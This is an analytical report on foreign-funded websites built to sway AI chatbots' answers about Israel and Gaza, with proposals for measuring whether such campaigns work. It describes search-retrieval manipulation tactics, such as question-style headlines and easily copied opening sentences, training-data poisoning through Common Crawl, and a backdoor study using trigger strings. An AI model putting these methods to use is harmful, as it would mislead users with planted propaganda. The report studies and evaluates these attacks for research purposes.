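Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, later raised the same issue with Perplexity about the Hanover Institute. He told The Guardian (*Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel*, 2026) that the company gave much the same answer, saying users could visit the website and judge it for themselves, but he questioned how many people do that.

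### The Hanover Institute as a comparison

Piro, the contractor behind the Hanover Institute, is a New York company whose co-founder Daniel Rosenberg produced the film *Inside Man*, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Its contracts were far smaller than Parscale's. The Jerusalem Post found two work orders worth $1 million in total, including $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" that probably paid for Hanover's reports, although this isn't explicit in the filings.

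Piro tailored the pages more closely to chatbot questions than Clock Tower X did. Many headlines on Factsignal and Paxpoint are statements, while nearly all of Hanover's are questions. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by answering its headline with the statement that no court has entered a verdict and there have been no trials or convictions. A chatbot could copy that sentence without reading further. The Guardian found the same point about the lack of a verdict in 20 of the reports.

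404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes some of the answers as "word salad nonsense." 404 Media ran three of the articles through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, and it classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-generated. The articles cited real sources but didn't link to them.

#### The August tests

Politico revealed the operation on 14 August in *Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions*. In tests described in that story, ChatGPT cited Hanover when asked neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, records that Perplexity also cited Hanover.

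Accounts differ on who ran these tests. *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza*, published by CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, credits Politico. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026), published by the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, credits Piro. If Piro ran them, the results are a contractor's report of its own success and deserve about as much trust as the claims of Parscale's team.

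Politico is more likely to have run the test. Its story appeared in its lobbying newsletter, Politico Influence, whose name is shortened to "PI" in the story's opening words. Midlane could easily have read "PI" as short for Piro.

The Jerusalem Post then ran its own test, asking chatbots "Is the IDF the most moral army?" Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover. Claude and Gemini didn't cite it, and Grok used no sources. The newspaper doesn't report what Perplexity concluded. Hanover's reports tend to avoid a plain yes or no, so an answer based on them might have been vague instead of favourable to Israel.

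Novara reported the opposite result on 21 August. It put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and none of them used Hanover as a source. Like the Washington Examiner, it didn't publish its questions or the number of attempts.

The positive results still show how quickly chatbots can find new pages. Hanover published its reports from 6 to 14 August, so the pages ChatGPT cited in the Politico story were at most eight days old. The Guardian found that Hanover was not yet in Common Crawl, and no model on the market could have learned from the pages that soon, so the chatbots must have found them by searching.

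They also show that chatbots can cite a page that isn't well written and doesn't link to its sources. This seems to conflict with the advice from Parscale's team to use solid sourcing, unless simply naming the World Bank and United Nations agencies is enough for a chatbot. The question headlines may have mattered more, but nobody has tested Hanover's pages with and without them.

#### The effect of the news coverage

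By the time The Guardian published its report on 26 August, the exposure of Hanover had begun to affect the answers. When the newspaper asked ChatGPT for new research from Hanover, ChatGPT linked to four reports but warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists," and also linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting.

As in the Paxpoint test, the question named the publisher, so ChatGPT had a reason to retrieve news about it. A question about starvation in Gaza might still lead ChatGPT to a Hanover report without the warning. But chatbots can also retrieve critical coverage, and large news organizations are much more likely than a new website to appear in their answers.

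The coverage seems to have stopped Hanover from publishing, at least for a while. The Guardian found no new Hanover reports after the first stories appeared. In September, *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) described a successor of sorts, IsraelFact.com. The site had published at least 119 articles in a month, each with a question as its headline, as part of a $1 million effort. That matches the value of Piro's two work orders, so Piro may be behind this site too.

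IsraelFact's notice, "Israel pays for this site," is plainer than the ones on Parscale's websites, which say that an American company distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. A chatbot would be less likely to miss the meaning of IsraelFact's notice, but only if the text it retrieves includes the notice.

### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the citation tests leave out a good deal that a reader would want to know:

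| Date in 2026 | Tester | Websites | Chatbots that cited them | Chatbots that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Washington Examiner | Parscale's | None | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| April | Axios | Parscale's | None | ChatGPT |
| July | Quincy Institute for Drop Site | Parscale's | Perplexity, Copilot | Not clear |
| 14 August | Probably Politico | Hanover | ChatGPT, possibly Perplexity | Not clear |
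| Mid-August | The Jerusalem Post | Hanover | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| 21 August | Midlane for Novara | Hanover | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

The results differed most clearly by product. Perplexity cited one of the contractors' websites in at least two of the three or four tests that included it, while Claude cited none in three tests and Gemini cited none in two. Perplexity is built around search, so it usually retrieves pages before answering. The others sometimes answer without searching, as Grok apparently did when The Jerusalem Post questioned it.

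Products from one company can behave differently. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions to test how six chatbots and four search engines handled foreign propaganda. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google makes both a chatbot and such summaries, so a good result for Gemini wouldn't show what someone sees at the top of a Google search.

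Part of the explanation is that chatbots use different search providers. Claude relies on an outside provider, while Copilot can use Bing, Microsoft's own search engine. Allyvia may appear in one search index but not in another.

Timing may explain why chatbots cited Parscale's websites in July but not in March or April. By July the campaign had published many more pages, search engines had had more time to find them, and many of the newer articles had footnotes. But the July test also used different chatbots from the earlier tests. Nobody repeated the Washington Examiner's prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July, so the published results can't show whether the websites had become more visible or the chatbots tested in July were more likely to cite them.

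The wording of the questions probably helped in the two clearest cases. Drop Site's question was close to Allyvia's whole purpose, and The Jerusalem Post's was almost identical to a Hanover headline, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" Novara's questions were only "similar." If they were further from Hanover's headlines, that alone could explain the difference in results. Axios's failed search shows that borrowing a website's language doesn't guarantee a citation, at least on ChatGPT.

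A chatbot's answer can also depend on who is asking. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that the structure of its answers to election questions, including how they cited government websites, differed significantly depending on whether this memory was on. A reporter who has spent weeks asking ChatGPT about Brad Parscale might get more warnings about his websites, or more links to them, than a first-time user would. Location and language matter too. In the country comparison that Ynet covered, ChatGPT emphasized self-defence and terrorism in Israel, and regional power and stability in Turkey.

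Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. If Perplexity's citations vary between runs anywhere near as much as ChatGPT's did in Chen and Koudas's study, The Jerusalem Post and Novara could have asked the same question on the same afternoon and reported opposite results.

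## How to tell whether a campaign changed the answers

Repeating the journalists' questions a few hundred times would make their results depend much less on luck, but it wouldn't show that Parscale's websites had changed anything. Chatbots' answers about Israel also change when a war starts or stops, when a developer releases a new model, and when other websites publish new pages. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would need to know how chatbots answered before it began, and how their answers changed on subjects the campaign didn't target.

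### Choosing the questions

Researchers should choose the questions before they see any answers, publish them with a date, and leave them unchanged. A tester who tries forty questions and reports only the three that led to a campaign website can make a rare event look common.

Neutral questions are hard to write because people who follow the subject closely tend to pick up one side's vocabulary. Researchers could ask a few hundred members of the public what they would type to find out about American military aid to Israel, and use their answers as the test questions. Few people would probably ask, as Drop Site did, whether it is "beneficial" to "enhance military cooperation."

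The choice of topics can matter as much as the wording. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a panel transcript, a researcher named Bodnar describes an audit of whether chatbots cited Russian state media. Bodnar's team chose four chatbots with different capabilities and design philosophies, and five topics within the war in Ukraine. They wanted to see whether any topic had a data void, meaning so little reliable material that a propagandist's pages face hardly any competition.

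Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives an extreme example. Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike. They had invented Hansen, so nobody else had written about him. Lawfare also reports that NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of about 150 websites, and that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. NewsGuard chose claims that Pravda was already spreading, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda when people ask ordinary questions about Ukraine.

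An audit of Parscale's websites could mislead in the same way if its questions were only about Israeli start-ups, or only about genocide. Researchers should include both kinds of topic and report the results separately.

They also need control questions, on topics that the campaign doesn't address but that are otherwise open to much the same influences. These are hard to find because the campaign covers war, law, trade, technology and religion. Israeli housing costs or the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the army might work, if a search of the filed pages confirmed that the websites didn't cover them.

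### Recording a baseline

A baseline needs chatbot answers collected before the campaign published its first pages. According to the Quincy Institute, Parscale's operation has been posting since October 2025, and nobody has published answers collected for this purpose before then.

The best substitute may be the answers FDD collected for its study of Al Jazeera citations. FDD asked its questions about Gaza in October and November 2025, when the campaign websites were new or not yet online. Researchers could ask the same questions again and compare the sources and answers. The comparison would be rough, because FDD apparently asked each chatbot each question only once, and a ceasefire began in the middle of the study.

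Measuring the answers only once before the campaign and once after would leave a lot unexplained. The Hanover Institute, Piro's website for Israel, covers many of the same subjects as Parscale's. Porath reports that it published 73 of its 124 papers on two days, 12 and 13 August 2026. Someone comparing January's answers with September's could easily mistake Piro's effect for Parscale's. With weekly measurements, researchers could at least see whether the answers had changed before August.

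The chatbots also change. Anthropic described its work on low-quality sources to the Washington Examiner, and that work could make Claude cite the campaign's websites less over time, even if the websites improved.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose a chatbot cites a campaign website in a share *p* of its answers. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no citation in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual way to find the highest plausible share is to set that chance at 5 per cent, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

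| Tries, all without a citation | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |

A single failed search, like the one Axios ran, therefore rules out almost nothing. Even if ChatGPT cited Parscale's websites in 95 per cent of such answers, one search in twenty would not turn them up. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same result as the formula.

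The limit applies to each chatbot separately. If 300 answers are split evenly among five chatbots, each chatbot has 60, and finding no citations in 60 answers is compatible with a citation rate of about 5 per cent.

The assumption that the answers are independent is hard to meet. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but if a website's pages are relevant to only two of the questions, repeating the other 28 adds very little. The real upper limit would then be between 1 and 10 per cent. Answers collected on the same afternoon also share a search index, and answers from one account may share its memory of earlier chats. A better test uses many questions, spreads the runs over several weeks, and starts each run without any chat history.

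### Scoring citations and stance

Software can count citations by checking each link against a list of the campaign's web addresses. Deciding whether an answer favours Israel takes judgment, so researchers should score it separately. An answer can cite Factsignal and contradict it, or favour Israel without citing any of the campaign's websites.

At least two people should rate each answer for stance, using written rules agreed on before the study. The rules would have to cover awkward cases, such as an answer that gives both sides but ends with Israel's. The raters shouldn't know which chatbot wrote an answer, when, or what it cited, because someone who sees a link to Allyvia may well read the text as more pro-Israel than it is.

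Researchers can't always hide from raters whether an answer was recorded before or after the campaign. An answer that mentions the 2026 war with Iran, for example, can't come from a 2025 baseline. Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling the answers and checking how often two raters agree. If the raters often disagree, a change of a few points in the average score is weak evidence that the answers changed.

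Accuracy also needs its own score. An answer could become more favourable to Israel because a chatbot had corrected a mistake or made a new one.

### Comparing targeted and control questions

Suppose that, before the campaign, 20 per cent of answers to both sets of questions favoured Israel. A year later, researchers ask the same questions again:

| Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
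| On subjects the campaign covers | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| On subjects it doesn't cover | 20% | 26% | +6 points |

The share of favourable answers rose by 10 points on the campaign's subjects. It also rose by 6 points on the control questions, which covered subjects the campaign never touched, perhaps because of a new model. Subtracting 6 from 10 leaves an estimated effect of 4 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Without the control questions, the campaign would appear to have caused the whole 10-point rise.

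The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the assumption can fail in many ways. A war could change answers about the Israeli army while hardly affecting answers about housing. If the war alone would have moved answers to the targeted questions up by 10 points, the campaign achieved nothing. The estimate would be too low if the websites' general praise of Israel also affected the answers about housing, because the subtraction would then remove part of the campaign's effect.

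Researchers could partly check this by measuring both groups several times before the campaign. If the two groups had risen and fallen together for months, it would be more reasonable to expect them to keep doing so. Researchers could also repeat the calculation with a different set of control questions. If the estimate changed from 4 points to minus 1, they should not trust either figure.

The estimate combines four percentages, each with its own error, so it is more uncertain than people may expect. With *n* independent answers behind each percentage, the standard error is the square root of (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) / *n*. With 300 answers per percentage, the margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is nearly 10 points either way, so researchers couldn't tell a 4-point effect from none. With 2,000, it falls to just under 4 points, but raters would have to read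 all 8,000 answers for each chatbot.

Companies that sell this kind of work publish much simpler comparisons. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) describes a case study by the company behind res.ai, the service Piro used to build the Hanover Institute's website. The company says it published about 70 pieces in six weeks for a cybersecurity client, and that the share of questions where chatbots cited the client rose from 14 to 75 per cent.

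A rise that large in six weeks probably isn't just background change. But the company took its own measurements, and NoonPost mentions no control questions. A vendor that chooses the questions and then writes pages to match them should do well on those questions. The rise was also in citations of a cybersecurity firm, which is weak evidence about whether chatbots would take a different side on Gaza.

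### Removing the source

A chatbot that cites a campaign page might have given the same answer without it. Several other pages may have contained the same claim, or the model's training may have already made that answer likely. Perplexity answered "Yes" to Drop Site's question and cited Allyvia as its first source, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

NoonPost also reports that Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used Parscale's websites as sources when Drop Site asked about the benefits of technological cooperation between the United States and Israel. This adds Gemini to the chatbots that have used the websites, but a chatbot asked about benefits is likely to list benefits whatever sources it uses.

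NoonPost points out that the way to tell is to ask the question many times with the source available and many times with it blocked. Suppose Perplexity answered "Yes" in 80 per cent of 200 runs with Allyvia and in 50 per cent of 200 runs without it. The margin of error on that 30-point difference would be about 9 points, so Allyvia would clearly have made a difference. If the figures were 80 and 78 per cent, Perplexity would have given most of the "Yes" answers without Allyvia, and it would take over 3,000 runs of each version to distinguish the 2-point difference from chance.

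Researchers should block all the campaign's websites at once. If they blocked only Allyvia, the search might replace it with Econora, and the answer could stay the same even if the campaign had influenced it. Some developer interfaces let testers exclude websites from a search, but FDD's figures for Al Jazeera suggest that these interfaces don't always behave like the public product. Researchers could also save the extracts a search returned and have the same model write the answer twice, with and without the campaign's extracts. This keeps the rest of the search results the same, but it leaves out whatever the search would have found in place of the campaign's websites.

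Removing the source also helps check the comparison with control questions. If chatbots retrieve campaign pages for only 1 per cent of the targeted questions, those pages can't directly change more than 1 per cent of the answers. An estimated effect of 4 points would then need another explanation, most likely chance or poorly matched control questions.

Much of the research on generative engine optimization doesn't test whether an answer's conclusion changed. The 2023 paper that named the field, which NoonPost cites, tested about 10,000 queries and found that adding citations, statistics and quotations made sources up to about 40 per cent more visible in some AI systems. Visibility meant how prominently an answer used a source, but an answer could quote a page at length and still disagree with it.

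### Training data

Blocking a website during a search doesn't remove what a model learned from it earlier. According to NoonPost, OpenAI uses one crawler to collect pages for ChatGPT's search and another to collect pages that may be used in training, and a website's owner can block either one. A page could therefore appear in ChatGPT's search results without becoming training data.

Drop Site looked for Parscale's websites in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. It found that the sites were archived 912 times between January and June 2026, including 220 times for Paxpoint, 158 for Allyvia, 108 for Factsignal and 106 for Cognitura. According to Correio do Brasil, Drop Site had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, query the archive and count the results, then checked a sample by hand.

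The total of 912 may count some articles more than once. Common Crawl distinguishes between pages new to the archive, return visits to pages it already holds, and duplicates within a single month. An article that its crawler saved in January, March and May could count three times. Looking at only the latest month would undercount the articles, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). A page missing from June's crawl may well be in an earlier one.

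Common Crawl (2026) collected 2.10 billion pages in June alone. Even if all 912 archivings had come from that month, they would have made up only about one page in 2.3 million. Drop Site called them "a drop in the bucket" but argued that very few documents may be enough to manipulate a chatbot.

#### What models keep from the archive

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has tested whether propaganda in the archive ends up in a model. Its paper *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

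The researchers then turned to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that hasn't had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. If it went on to reproduce the article almost word for word, it had almost certainly seen the text in training. Meta's training data ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles existed, so the researchers had to use older propaganda:

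| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News," part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Ordinary pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Checked pages had no article text | No |
| Press release about a Chinese state television documentary | Yes | Almost word for word |

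The Glassbridge pages failed because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it archived the pages without their text. The result for Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, is more relevant to Parscale. The operation had about ten times as many archived pages as his websites but left no trace that DFRLab could find. Meta may have filtered those pages out before training.

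The Doppelgänger pages may still have had an effect. DFRLab's method detects only whether a model can recite an article, and a model can absorb a claim without being able to recite the article it came from. Llama 3.1 is also an old model. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew" later models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but its tests don't measure opinions.

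#### The finding about 250 documents

The argument that a few hundred pages could be enough is based on a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with Britain's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute. Drop Site and DFRLab both cite the study, which found that about 250 malicious documents can create a "backdoor" in a language model, regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data.

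A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. The attacker puts the trigger in every malicious document, followed by the response they want the model to learn. Adding billions of ordinary pages to the training data doesn't weaken this association much, because the trigger hardly appears in them and so they don't contradict it.

Opinions about Israel are a very different case. Words like "Gaza" and "genocide" appear in a huge number of documents, many of which contradict Parscale's articles, and 250 more would have to compete with all of them. The campaign's articles also cover many subjects instead of repeating one lesson, and people asking about the war don't type a secret trigger. According to DFRLab, the largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about a thirtieth as many as the Llama model DFRLab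 tested.

The study gives developers good reason to worry about sabotage. If a few articles do sway answers on an obscure subject, it is because few other sources cover it (a data void), not because of a backdoor.

#### Testing a model's memory

Drop Site also asked chatbots questions that didn't seem to require a search, to see whether they could already give information the websites had published. NoonPost reports that signs of this were strongest for Gemini and Copilot, weaker for Perplexity, and absent for ChatGPT and Claude.

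These results are suggestive, but users of a public chatbot can't always tell whether it searched the web. A model might also have learned about Paxpoint from news stories about Parscale, or learned the same arguments from the many other publishers that make them.

A stronger test would use developer interfaces with search switched off. Researchers would compare a model whose training data ended before October 2025 with a later one from the same company. They would again ask targeted and control questions, because the two models would differ in many other ways. They could also look for an unusual phrase or mistake that appears only on the campaign websites. A model that repeated it without searching probably learned it from those websites or from someone who had copied them.

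### Polls and the client's opinion

Israel hired Parscale to improve its standing with Americans, but opinion polls alone can't show whether the campaign worked, because support for Israel was already falling when it began. *Israel Contracts New Firm To Train ChatGPT To Push Pro-Israel Narratives* (Elhusseiny, 2025), published as the campaign was starting, cites a New York Times/Siena poll that showed a sharp drop in American support. The Pew survey that Axios cited found that 60 per cent had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Without the campaign, that share might have been the same, higher or lower.

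National polls are also too imprecise to detect an effect that comes through chatbots. Suppose one American adult in ten asks a chatbot a single question about Israel during the year, and the campaign changes 4 per cent of the answers. Only 0.4 per cent of adults would then see a changed answer. Even if every one of them changed their mind, the shift would be too small to detect in a poll with a margin of error of two or three points.

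Chatbots' answers and public opinion can therefore move in opposite directions. In *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), critics of the Hanover Institute argue that Israel's strategy may shape chatbots' answers even while its standing with Americans keeps falling. To measure how much such answers persuade people, researchers could randomly assign participants to read answers written with or without the campaign's pages, then ask both groups the same questions about Israel.

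The client's reported frustration is also hard to interpret. Ynet relays a complaint about Parscale from Time that ends with "Things have only gotten worse," which seems to refer to Israel's position in general. A Foreign Ministry official told Time that one aim was to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel, and the campaign also paid influencers to post on social media. An official could be unhappy with all of that without having looked at a chatbot's answers.

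Israel's continued spending doesn't prove that the websites work, either, because the larger payments planned for 2026 may have been mainly for advertisements.
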